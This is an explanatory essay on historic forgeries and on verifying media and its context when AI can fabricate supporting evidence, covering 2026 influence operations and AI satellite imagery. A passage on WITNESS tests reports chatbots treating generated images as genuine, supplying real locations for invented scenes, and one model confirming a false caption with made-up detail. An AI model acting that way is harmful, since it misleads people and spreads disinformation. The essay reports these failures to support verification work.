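Kujau had also forged some of the comparison samples. He had spent years supplying fake Nazi documents to the businessman Fritz Stiefel. When Kujau showed him the first diary, Stiefel compared it with the Hitler manuscripts he already owned, and it was pronounced genuine, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*. The samples *Stern* gave its foreign experts also included Kujau forgeries.

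But contaminated samples explain only part of the mistake. Josef Henke was the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at West Germany's Federal Archives. In *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, he says the police examiners also received authentic Hitler autographs from the archives and still accepted Kujau's pages. A later examiner, Kenneth Rendell, worked more systematically and found that the capital letters E, H and K in the forgeries looked strikingly different from Hitler's.

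The federal police laboratory was already gathering better evidence. The Federal Archives had sent it nine of the documents in July 1982. On 28 March 1983 its expert told Heidemann and Henke that at least one sheet might contain whiteners that paper makers had not used in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding. *Stern* announced the diaries less than four weeks later.

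Henke then obtained three volumes, and he and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined them separately so that neither would influence the other. The entries contained almost nothing that hadn't appeared in newspapers. After four more volumes arrived, the two men found that Kujau had copied from a Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, including some of their errors. He had also misread Domarus. In 1937 Hitler congratulated a general, Franz Ritter von Epp, on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, Epp congratulates Hitler instead, which would mean that Hitler enlisted in 1887, two years before he was born.

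Some interior ministry officials still wanted more than historical arguments. Laboratory tests found that the paper, ink and binding all dated from after the early 1940s, and the Federal Archives announced the result on 6 May, two weeks after *Stern*'s announcement. Henke thought the tests had only confirmed what any historian of the period could have shown.

The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper nearly rejected the forged Hitler diaries. On his flight to Zurich to see them, he read *Stern*'s summary, in which Hitler knew beforehand that his deputy Rudolf Hess would fly to Britain in 1941. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, had told Trevor-Roper in person that he heard Hitler give an animal-like cry at the news, which suggested surprise. Trevor-Roper called the diaries' story rubbish before he landed. In the bank vault, he changed his mind because of the number of volumes and *Stern*'s assurances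 about the paper and the source. But all sixty volumes were in the same handwriting and came from one supplier, so they were still a single source. He vouched for the diaries in *The Times* before his doubts returned.

### Forged papers in real archives

Kujau's customers had only his word for where the diaries came from. John Drewe went further by planting false evidence where buyers would look for it. In 1986 he answered an advertisement by John Myatt, an art teacher who offered to paint "genuine fakes" for £150 (Bailey, 1999, *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century*). Myatt painted works in the style of Ben Nicholson, Alberto Giacometti and other modern artists, often in household emulsion. Drewe put far more effort into the paintings' false histories than into the paintings themselves.

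Drewe first needed access to archives. Sujo and Salisbury recount in *Provenance* that he offered the Tate Gallery two of Myatt's paintings as works by Roger Bissière, but Myatt was terrified that its curators would spot the fakes. Drewe took the paintings back, blaming a problem with their provenance, and gave the Tate's archives £20,000 instead. Once trusted with the records of two defunct London galleries, he inserted photographs of the fakes into them. He also tampered with catalogues in the National Art Library and files at the Institute of Contemporary Arts.

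A careful buyer could then check a painting's history and find it confirmed. The National Art Library held a catalogue, forged by Drewe, that included a fake Giacometti of a standing nude. An American bought the painting for $175,000. Drewe later persuaded the owner to consult Art Research Associates, a firm he had also invented, which authenticated the painting for a fee.

Drewe also got real people to vouch for him. He tricked the Servites, a Catholic order, into supplying a false history for a *Crucifixion* in the style of Graham Sutherland. Christie's sold the picture in 1993 for £1,437 and later said that an independent expert had confirmed it, according to The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999). Many of the fakes sold for similarly modest sums, which probably helped, because few buyers would pay for a long investigation of such a cheap picture.

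Sotheby's said it had examined archive material where possible and consulted recognised experts on each artist. These checks may not be independent, because an expert who has already seen a convincing exhibition history may be influenced by it when judging the paint.

People who knew the artists' work helped to expose the fraud. Leslie Waddington, a dealer who had been a friend of Jean Dubuffet, disliked the paint or perhaps the colours in pictures he saw up for auction in 1995. The Independent reported that he telephoned Scotland Yard within days. The Giacometti Association declared the standing nude a fake, and Sir Alan Bowness, a former director of the Tate, rejected two supposed Nicholsons. But Bowness had accepted other fake Nicholsons, so such judgement wasn't reliable either. Drewe's former partner also gave the police papers he had left behind. A London court sentenced Drewe to six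 years in prison in February 1999, more than a decade after the fraud began.

Someone used a similar method at Britain's National Archives, where investigators found 29 forged documents in 12 files. Martin Allen had cited all of them in his books on the Second World War. According to the forgeries, British agents used the royal family to deceive the Nazis, the Duke of Windsor leaked secrets to Hitler, and agents murdered the SS chief Heinrich Himmler on Winston Churchill's orders (Lewis, *Writer based books on forged national archive files*). Himmler died in British custody in 1945, but historians accept that he killed himself.

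Anyone who followed one of Allen's footnotes would have found the paper in the file he cited. The files belonged to several departments, including the Foreign Office, the War Office and the Cabinet Office, so the papers could seem to confirm one another independently. But according to Fenton, in *Martin Allen*, the forger typed all 29 papers on only four typewriters. An investigator who had compared the typing early on would have seen that the departments were not independent sources.

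The first warning came in October 2004, when a historian wrote to the archives with doubts. Staff made a limited examination but reached no firm conclusion. The following June, Ben Fenton of the *Daily Telegraph* raised questions about papers cited in Allen's latest book, and the newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five of them. The National Archives' *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* reports that all five were forgeries. Some of the letterheads dated 1945 had been made on a laser printer, which did not exist until decades later. The Irish Times' *Integrity of archives* adds that the forger got some names and titles wrong and faked signatures.

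The National Archives' catalogue is inconsistent about the later tests. According to one part, government laboratories tested all 24 of the further documents. Another part lists six untested documents that staff judged to be fakes because their format, dating and style resembled those of the proven forgeries.

The first of Allen's books to cite the forgeries appeared in 2000, so some of them went undetected for about five years. Dawn reported in 2008 that the papers entered the files after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with a book published that year. Allen said in 2005, "I think I have been set up", according to Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005). Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to bring a case, and no court has established who made or planted the papers.

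### The Killian documents

On 8 September 2004, two months before the American presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* presented four memos about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. They supposedly came from the personal files of Bush's commander, Jerry Killian, who had died in 1984. In the memos, Bush ignores an order to take a medical examination, and Killian complains of pressure to give Bush a favourable report.

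Official records already showed that Bush had stopped flying in 1972 after missing an examination, and CBS's producer thought the memos "meshed" with those records. This was weak corroboration, because a forger could have read the records too. Newsrooms relied on the same kind of corroboration with the fake Evin prison video.

CBS had only copies of the memos. The document examiner it relied on most could vouch for a signature but not for the memos as a whole, and two other examiners had raised concerns before the broadcast. CBS read the memos over the telephone to a retired general who had been Killian's superior, and he seemed to confirm them. He later said he had thought they were handwritten, and after seeing them he called them fakes.

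Within hours, people online pointed out that the memos looked as if they had been written on a modern word processor. The letters varied in width, and a small raised "th" followed some numbers. Some typewriters of the period could do one or both, so the argument continued. Peter Tytell, an examiner consulted by the panel that later investigated the broadcast, concluded that the typeface was Times New Roman and that someone had produced the memos on a computer.

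At the same time, CBS's source, a retired Texas National Guard officer named Bill Burkett, changed his account of how he got the memos. He had told CBS that they came from a fellow officer, whom the programme did not interview before broadcasting. He then said that a woman calling herself Lucy Ramirez had arranged for a stranger to hand them to him at a livestock show in Houston, and that he had burned the papers after copying them. CBS could not find her. On 20 September, 12 days after the broadcast, the network said it could not vouch for the memos.

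The panel's report, which CBS (2005) released the following January, criticised the programme for failing to establish a chain of custody by interviewing the memos' supposed original source. The panel did not say for certain that the memos were forgeries. *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather* (Goodale, 2005), named after the programme's presenter, calls them only "allegedly forged". The typeface is strong evidence that they were fake, but nobody has proved who made them.

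### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

In September 2012 Karen King, a Harvard historian of early Christianity, presented a scrap of papyrus the size of a business card. It contained the words "Jesus said to them, My wife" in Coptic, an Egyptian language. King claimed only that some early Christians had thought Jesus was married, not that he was.

Three leading specialists had told her the fragment looked authentic, though an anonymous reviewer severely criticised its grammar and handwriting. A year and a half later, carbon dating showed that the papyrus was old, and other tests found no obviously modern ingredient in the ink. Both results were weak evidence of authenticity, because a forger can buy blank scraps of old papyrus and mix ink from ancient recipes. A competent fake would pass these tests about as often as a genuine manuscript.

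The text fared worse, because it shared a strange typographical error with an edition of the Gospel of Thomas posted online in 2002. The owner had also given King a fragment of the Gospel of John in the same handwriting. Christian Askeland, a specialist in Coptic versions of John, recognised that its writer had copied a 20th-century printed edition, Christianity Today reports. By the end of 2014, most scholars thought the more famous fragment was also a fake, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society.

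Sabar investigated its ownership instead. The owner, who wanted to stay anonymous, had given King copies of three papers:

- a contract under which Hans-Ulrich Laukamp, a German toolmaker, sold him six papyri in November 1999, with a note that Laukamp had acquired them in East Germany in 1963
- a 1982 letter to Laukamp about the papyri from Peter Munro, an Egyptologist in Berlin
- an unsigned, undated note that seemed to describe the fragment about Jesus's wife

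Laukamp, Munro and the colleague Munro had supposedly consulted were all dead, and King thought the history was almost impossible to know. She told Sabar that the papers weren't good data because a scan of a photocopy was only "an image of an image".

Using those images, Sabar found that the street address on Munro's letter had never existed. He also collected other letters Munro had written and found that this letter's typeface didn't appear in them until the early 1990s, and that Munro's institute had adopted the letterhead in about April 1990. The letter also lacked a special German character that Munro normally used.

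The contract had problems that no document examiner would have found. Laukamp's relatives said he had fled East Germany by swimming across a lake, apparently in 1961, so to buy papyri there in 1963 he would have had to sneak back in and escape again. The owner said Laukamp signed the contract in Florida on 12 November 1999, but the relatives remembered him at his dying wife's bedside in Berlin.

The owner was Walter Fritz, a former Egyptology student who had taken a class with Munro. Fritz first told Sabar that he had never studied the subject and didn't own the papyrus. But he had registered the web address gospelofjesuswife.com more than three weeks before King's announcement. He later admitted that he owned the papyrus and had lied to King about who translated the text. He denies forging anything. Sabar's evidence against the ownership papers is strong, but it doesn't prove who wrote on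 the papyrus. King said the evidence "tips the balance" towards forgery, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Inside Story of a Controversial New Text About Jesus*.

### Was the context harder to forge?

| Forgery | Invented support | Checks it passed | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine | A gift tied to a known legend | Inclusion in Church law | Wrong words and dates, missing coins | About 700 years |
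| Hitler Diaries | Rescue from a real plane crash | Handwriting comparison | Copied errors, modern paper and ink | 2 weeks after announcement |
| Drewe's paintings | Altered gallery records | Archive searches, some experts | Dealers and experts, then police | About 9 years |
| National Archives papers | Placement in genuine files | Readers' trust in the archive | Laser printing, shared typewriters | Up to 5 years |
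| Killian documents | A dead officer's private files | A signature check, a phone call | Typeface, a changed story | 12 days |
| Gospel of Jesus's Wife | A contract, a letter and a note | Carbon dating, ink tests | Copied text, then false ownership papers | Under 4 years |

Jones's claim is only partly right. Drewe's records and the planted government papers went undetected for years, and in both cases examining the object exposed the forgery before examining its paper trail did. Sabar's thorough vetting discredited the papyrus's ownership story, but he published his findings nearly four years after King's announcement. According to the Biblical Archaeology Society, Owen Jarus of the website LiveScience had looked into the ownership in 2015 and come to suspect that Fritz was the owner.

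The checks differed in whether the forger could alter the sources consulted. A buyer who looked up one of Drewe's pictures at the Tate was relying on a file that Drewe had altered. Sabar asked Laukamp's relatives and collected Munro's other letters, which the forger could not change. Jones seems right that a false history is hard to sustain against sources like these, but a few papers are enough if nobody looks beyond them, as the forensic specialists correctly said.

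### How forgers made the checks fail

A comparison is only as good as the samples. Suppose a handwriting examiner reports a match 95 percent of the time when one person wrote both documents and 5 percent of the time when different people did. With genuine samples, a match has a likelihood ratio of 19. Now suppose there is an even chance that anyone who forged the diary also forged the samples. A fake will then match with probability

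0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

and the ratio falls to 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Hiring more examiners barely helps if they all receive the same samples. Drewe's buyers had this problem too, since the photographs they used to confirm a picture were photographs of his fakes. An investigator can avoid it by getting her own samples, as Sabar did, from people with no connection to the seller.

A true event can also explain away missing evidence. The plane crash gave Kujau's story some real history and explained why nobody had seen the diaries for nearly forty years. A careful buyer should ask whether the event accounts for this particular item or would equally fit any item a forger might make.

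Most of the people deceived had something to gain. According to Henke, *Stern*'s reporters and managers expected to make a fortune and kept the magazine's own historians out of the project. CBS's producer had pursued the Bush story for years, and the papyrus suited King's work on women in early Christianity. King still consulted specialists and agreed to laboratory tests, which a forger could prepare for, but she did not investigate the ownership story.

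In several cases the person who could have settled the matter couldn't be questioned. Killian, Munro and Laukamp were dead, CBS couldn't find Lucy Ramirez, and Heidemann kept his general's identity secret. A hidden source isn't proof of forgery, because honest sources may need protection too, like the people who sent out the videos from the Kahrizak morgue in Iran. But an editor can still insist on learning a source's name in confidence and having someone she trusts speak to him, which *Stern*'s editors didn't do before paying millions.

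### The forgeries nobody caught

In all six cases, somebody noticed something wrong. Caslon Analytics' *Forgery profile* quotes Theodore Rousseau, an American curator, as saying that people can discuss only the bad forgeries, because "the good ones are still hanging on the walls".

Drewe's fraud gives a rare estimate of how many fakes go undetected. Detectives traced just over 60 and feared that at least 110 more were in circulation. If they were right, they had found about a third, even though the painter had confessed. The rest may have been missed because their paint or paperwork was better, or because their owners never questioned them.

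Because of this gap, counting cases is a risky way to judge which kind of fakery is harder. Imagine 200 forgeries, of which 100 have a flawed object and a perfect history and 100 have a perfect object and a flawed history. Laboratories examine every object and catch 80 of the first group. Researchers trace the ownership of only ten from the second group and catch all ten. A historian who saw that 80 of the 90 known forgeries were exposed by the object might conclude that provenance is easier to fake, even though the two flaws were equally common and researchers had checked far fewer histories than objects.

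Several of these cases also depended on physical evidence that a digital file doesn't have, such as whitener in the paper or toner on a letterhead. The cases in which critics had only copies are better guides to digital evidence. Valla worked from the text of the decree, CBS's critics from pictures of the memos, and Sabar partly from a scan of a photocopy.

Even those critics had an advantage that an investigator of a new war video usually lacks. Each forger was imitating an earlier period and mistakenly included a title, typeface or letterhead from a later one. Someone who fabricates a video of this morning's air strike is imitating his own period, so he is far less likely to make that kind of mistake.

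## Which checks survive when AI fabricates the context

A forger who gets every date right still has to explain where his video came from. He can support his account with a news article about the event, a leaked document, a witness with a history on social media, a satellite picture and perhaps a second camera angle. John Drewe, who planted false records in London archives, had to make and place his supporting evidence by hand. AI can now produce a first version of most such evidence in minutes.

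Supporting material used to be good evidence partly because it was tedious to fake. Suppose 30 percent of genuine clips come with an article, a document and footage from a second angle, and only 1 percent of fakes once did. Having all three then carried a likelihood ratio of 30. If 20 percent of fakes now have them, the ratio drops to 1.5, and even consistent supporting material is very weak evidence that a clip is genuine.

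But in the main cases that came to light in 2026, people did more of the fabricating themselves than this might suggest.

### The research centre and the school events

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It included a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

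The centre's staff were real local researchers. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators hired them, paid their salaries and directed their work under the invented name Mia Clark. OpenAI found more than 60 articles, many of them original research, and thought the researchers did not know who they were working for.

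Someone who vetted the centre by reading its articles or calling its authors would have found honest people doing ordinary research. The employer was false, but an investigator would have had to ask who paid the salaries and whether anyone had ever met Mia Clark to discover that.

The operators also used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio. Some of this material spread online, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. But fake material was a minority of what they asked for, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They mostly had the chatbot write reports to their superiors.

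The operators' most successful scheme needed almost no AI-generated material. They posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to the operators, some schools did so and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish report about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

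Photographs of a school event like this would pass every check on place, date and authenticity, because the event happened. A local news report and the pupils would corroborate them. Only the email was false, and the school was in the best position to find that out, by ringing the education authority on a number it already had.

OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign reaches into public debate, the first it had reported disrupting at that level. The operators' own reports are poor evidence of reach, because the operators exaggerated their successes and took credit for things they hadn't done. The politician's response and the official denials are better evidence, because outsiders can confirm them.

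### Seven authors and nearly 100 articles

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch long articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and midsize publications. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the pitches. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI traced nearly 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026.

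One of these outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, though this doesn't show how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Across the campaigns it examined, OpenAI found that stories planted in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did.

In 2024 Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that AI let such operations produce more but didn't help them reach an audience, LAist reported. Both October 2026 operations got around this by using somebody else's audience. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thinks an Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years ago.

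An operation that relies on editors is also easier to check. According to an NBC News count that NPR cites, the British-based *Middle East Monitor* ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. An editor who confirmed each new writer's identity would have needed only four checks, however many articles the four submitted. A model can write an article and fill in an author's profile, but it can't supply a former colleague whom the editor already knows.

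### Borrowed reputations

In August 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian operation, which promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Investigators examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science.

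Only two of the 36 articles in the sample were not copied, so anyone who picked three and searched for a sentence from each would have found at least one copy. This worked because the operators stole articles. If a model had written them, there would have been no original to find, just as a reverse image search finds no earlier copy of a newly generated clip. Writing to the food scientist would work whether the articles were stolen or generated.

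The Burke operation reached few people. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and typical posts on other platforms got few views. ChatGPT's role was also small. The operators used it mainly for promotional posts, and OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the website.

Someone can also buy a publication with a genuine past. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* summarises an investigation by the news site Futurism into three Australian brothers whose company had bought dozens of established news titles. The company published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names, many with invented credentials. After Futurism asked about them, the company deleted dozens of profiles and articles and admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". It kept publishing AI-generated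 stories under general "editorial team" bylines or the names of real people.

A site's age is weaker evidence than it was. A newspaper with fifteen years of real reporting may have been sold, and its articles may now come from the same kind of source as those on a site registered last month. Archived copies of its staff page from before and after the sale would show when the old reporters disappeared and the new names arrived. The owner can rewrite the newspaper's website but can't change copies saved by an outside archive.

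### Satellite pictures at the press of a button

Investigators have relied on satellite images to check almost everything else. In *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026), Jake Godin of Bellingcat says they were "kind of a safe bet" because a few companies and institutions control them and a camera hundreds of miles up is hard to imitate. But early in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian media carried fake images of damage at an American base in Bahrain, apparently made by applying Google's AI to pictures from Google Earth.

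On 30 July Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth that worked in much the same way. AFP's reporters tried it the next day and generated images of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia and a nuclear site in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Brumfiel's colleagues at NPR made an image of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies conflict footage, said people were already using the tool to add military positions and relabel buildings as schools. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July, saying it wanted to build stronger safeguards.

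Google pointed out that the images carried its invisible SynthID watermark. The watermark helps an investigator who has a good copy, but not a viewer who sees a picture in a feed and never checks. AFP says an AI-altered satellite image of a destroyed American base drew millions of views early in the war, months before Google added the button.

A fake made from Google Earth imagery will show the same roads and roofs as Google Earth, so the match is almost no evidence that the image is real. An investigator should compare the suspect image with images from another operator, preferably several taken after the supposed damage.

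If a forged picture shows a hangar in ruins on 3 March, real pictures from the following days will show it standing. Say that half of all satellite passes give a clear enough view of the roof, independently of one another. With five later passes, the chance of at least one clear view is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

With only one pass, it is 0.5. The forger can't prevent this by improving his picture. He would have to alter later images in the archives of every company that photographs the base, or hope that nobody can get them.

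### When the archive closes

Some satellite images were unavailable for part of 2026. Planet Labs, which stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April, had restored them by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026) reports that later in July the European Union agreed to hold back Copernicus satellite images of the Gulf for 24 hours at the request of the United States.

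The restrictions then returned. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cites a November *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was putting new pressure on commercial companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. At the end of the month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that images of the Middle East war were being withheld at Washington's request.

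NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) attributes the restrictions to fears in the administration and Congress that Iran uses the pictures to target American bases. Abdel-Ghani's headline gives a different motive, to hide what American strikes have done. Both could be true, and the effect on an investigator is the same either way.

A delay of 24 hours hardly affects a historian, but it matters a good deal to a newsroom because a fake picture of a burning base can have most of its effect within a day. A longer restriction is worse, since it may leave the investigator in the hangar example with one pass or none instead of five. The companies still hold authentic pictures, and nobody has accused them of altering any, but a government fighting in the war can influence who sees the pictures and when.

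### Asking a chatbot where and when

Investigators can use AI too, and if it reduced the work of checking as quickly as the work of faking, the extra volume of fakes would matter less. Geolocation already takes less work. Poynter reported in February 2026 that Bellingcat had tested 24 language models on identifying where photographs were taken, and that Google's AI Mode did best. The researchers still wanted a person to confirm each answer.

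Confirming a location takes much less time than finding one. Suppose a manual search takes three hours, checking a suggested location takes ten minutes, and the model is right 40 percent of the time. An investigator who tries the model first spends ten minutes checking its suggestion and still needs the full search 60 percent of the time. On average that is 10 + 0.6 × 180, or 118 minutes instead of 180. The model saves about an hour per clip even though it is usually wrong, because the investigator can quickly rule out a bad guess on a map.

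A map can help confirm where a picture is set, but there is no equivalent for confirming that the picture is real. In tests that WITNESS described for the Reuters Institute, ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted a generated "CCTV" image of Times Square as genuine, citing its billboard and red staircase as landmarks. Both identified the place correctly but wrongly treated a recognisable place as evidence that the image came from a camera.

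ChatGPT made a different mistake with an AI-generated night-vision clip labelled "CCTV – Gaza Border". It suggested two real crossings, Erez and Kerem Shalom, as locations for the invented scene. Early in 2025, Full Fact had found that Grok and Google Lens similarly supplied routes and station locations for AI-generated pictures of an attack on a train. Anyone who posts such an answer adds to the fabricated context without any further work by the forger.

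The wording of a question also changed the result. Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when WITNESS asked neutrally. When the researchers said they had read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini confirmed the claim and made up supporting detail. An investigator who pastes a viral caption into the question may therefore get false confirmation of it. Gemini also accepted the false timestamp on the burned shopping centre in Kut until someone asked the right question, so it had the necessary fact but hadn't applied it.

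WITNESS ran these tests in late 2025, and today's chatbots are much stronger, so these particular failures may no longer occur. None of the models at first questioned the date on a picture of an explosion labelled "10 October 2025, Gaza", but WITNESS got better answers when it repeated the test. An AI agent with a standing instruction to look up the recent history of every building it recognises would probably have caught the Kut picture unprompted.

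Better models will help forgers as well as investigators. If an agent can check shadows, street furniture and recent fires for a few cents, a forger can run the same agent on his own fake and correct any errors it finds. Any check that relies only on public information becomes cheaper for both sides. Asking one model ten times also can't replace consulting ten sources, because the runs will tend to share the same mistakes.

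### What each check demands of a forger

A check is hard to defeat if it forces the forger to control something outside his own computer. The table gives rough judgements of how hard each check is to defeat for a single clip.

| Check | What the forger must control | Does AI make this cheaper? | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest posting | Which copy appears first, and the history of the account that posts it | Yes for a new clip or a new account; little for an account with years of real contacts | Minutes, but an empty search proves little |
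| Geolocation | The appearance of one place | Yes, wherever public photographs exist | Minutes to days; AI suggestions shorten the search |
| Chronolocation | Shadows, weather and dated changes in the scene | Yes for anything he can look up; little for changes nobody has published | An hour or more |
| Several angles | Views that agree, and separate people to post them | Increasingly for the views; much less for the people | Hours to sync, longer to trace who filmed |
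| Satellite time series | Later images in several operators' archives | Yes for a single fake picture; no for the archives | Free to very expensive, if access is open |
| Custody records | An outside archive's log, or a trusted signing key | Yes for loose paperwork; little for the log | Minutes if a log exists; nobody can create one afterwards |
| Official records | Entries in a hospital's or agency's own system | Yes for forged copies; little for the entries | A telephone call or months of requests |
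| Live witnesses | People who keep to a false story under questioning | Yes on a video call; little in person | Hours each, plus travel and risk |

AI makes it easy to produce fake records, but it helps much less with changing records that somebody else already holds. A forged hospital list may look perfect, but the hospital's own system still has no record of the invented patient.

Agreement between several camera angles is the hardest of these checks to judge. A world model, such as those Google has built to let users move through simulated places, could produce two fake views that agree, because both can come from one scene. None of the operations that OpenAI described included a convincing set of matching angles. If forgers manage to produce one, comparing views will be weaker evidence on its own than it was in the Alex Pretti case, and verification will depend more on the bystanders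 who filmed them.

A larger fabrication also gives an investigator more to catch. Suppose each supporting item has a 10 percent chance of contradicting some outside record. If the chances are independent, a set of 20 items has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, chance of containing at least one contradiction. Checking all 20 might take 20 hours. Checking five at random would take five hours and have a 41 percent chance of finding a contradiction. If better models cut the risk per item to 2 percent, even the full check would find one only about a third of the time. Since each added item increases the risk of being caught, a forger may do better to release a clip with no supporting context.

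Henk van Ess told Poynter that visual forensics is 60 to 70 percent human work. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, told Columbia Journalism Review that open-source investigation once needed a laptop, a phone and maybe a camera, but now takes costly software. Emily Tripp, who runs the monitoring group Airwars, worries that non-profits can't compete with newsrooms that can afford the best satellite pictures.

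If a team can check 20 clips a day, its coverage falls from 10% to 1% when the daily number of clips rises from 200 to 2,000. No plausible gain in speed will let the team keep up if forgers keep adding more, so it has to choose which clips to check. Imogen Piper of *The Washington Post* says investigators shouldn't try to debunk every viral AI video. They can prioritize claims that a newspaper is about to print or a politician has repeated, which are far fewer than the claims in circulation.

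Investigators can also look for the operator behind many items. *Turning OSINV inside the machine* (Di Salvo, 2026) describes open-source investigators turning from individual falsehoods to the bot networks and generative systems that produce them. A single finding about who runs a network, like the one about the accounts that spread the Evin prison video, can discredit thousands of posts without anyone checking each one.

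### Records the forger cannot reach

These comparisons support a principle that many investigators already follow, which is that the strongest checks use records that predate the dispute and that the forger doesn't control. An old news photograph exposed the Evin video, and the original journal articles exposed the Burke Institute. OpenAI's logs exposed the front research centre because its operators had typed their plans and boasts into a system they couldn't edit. Linvill thinks that using AI as a shortcut helped get them caught.

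Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI didn't say which publications ran the Iranian articles, so others had to identify the publications themselves. A forger who runs an open model on his own machine leaves no log with any company.

If an old record is public, the forger can use it too. Whoever made the Evin video seems to have started from the photograph that later exposed it as fake. A record is therefore a stronger check if the forger never saw it. For a clip of a damaged shop, that could be photos on the owner's phone from the week before, showing a repaired shutter that never appeared on Street View.

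Records from before an event can't show that it happened. A satellite image of a street from last month can't show whether a missile hit it this morning. For that, an investigator needs records that people or machines made routinely during the event, before anyone knew it would be disputed. Ambulance call logs and a power company's records of line failures can confirm a strike, but they barely help to authenticate a video of one. A traffic camera at the same junction is more useful because it shows where the vehicles stood, which an investigator can compare with the video.

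A record isn't safe just because the forger doesn't own it. Drewe got into the Tate's archive without owning it. Records can also become unavailable when no forger is involved, as in 2026, when satellite companies' customers lost access to pictures because a government asked. An investigator should find out who can add to a record, who can remove it from view, and whether either has a stake in the answer. It is better to have two record holders with opposing interests than one who seems neutral.

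The school events in Peru fit the principle least well. Every record of them could be genuine, early and independently held, and the story that reached Poland would still mislead, because the operators had arranged the events themselves. Checking the photographs more thoroughly would only have made them more convincing. Checking the education authority's records would have exposed the scheme, because the authority never sent those instructions.

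Questioning a witness works even when there is no older record to check against. A forger can coach someone to describe a blast, but can't know that a reporter will ask which neighbour's dog was barking or where the power went out first. An archive is also hard to prepare for if the forger can't predict which part someone will consult. A check that everyone runs in the same order is easier to prepare for, which is a reason for newsrooms to publish their methods after an investigation and vary their questions during it.

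Many of the best records are private. A hospital may refuse to show a reporter its admissions records, and a satellite company may decline to sell the relevant picture. Reporters can only ask again or look elsewhere, but a judge can sometimes order the holder to produce the record.

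## How courts handle recordings that may be fabricated

A party in an American federal court usually needs no outside records to put a recording before a jury, because the threshold for authentication is low.

### What Rule 901 requires

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party that offers a recording must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party says it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the recording is genuine. If so, the jury sees it and decides whether it is genuine after hearing both sides. A judge who thinks a video is 70 percent likely to be fake should still admit it if reasonable jurors could find it genuine.

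The rule lists several ways to meet this standard, and lawyers mostly use three for recordings. The first is a witness with knowledge, such as the woman who filmed a fight or a colleague who recognises a voice on a call. The second is distinctive characteristics, meaning that the recording's contents and circumstances fit what the party claims it is. A lawyer who points to a familiar kitchen in a video is using a simple form of contextual verification. The third is a reliable process, which lets a party authenticate CCTV footage by showing that the system produces accurate results, even if nobody was watching at the time. The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing this third route. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* tests his proposal against federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026.

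Recognising the voice, matching the room, and showing that the recording system worked are all weaker evidence of authenticity than they were. A colleague may mistake a cloned voice for the real one, and a kitchen may match because the forger had a photograph of it. Even if a CCTV system works perfectly, someone can alter the file after exporting it.

### When a party says "deepfake"

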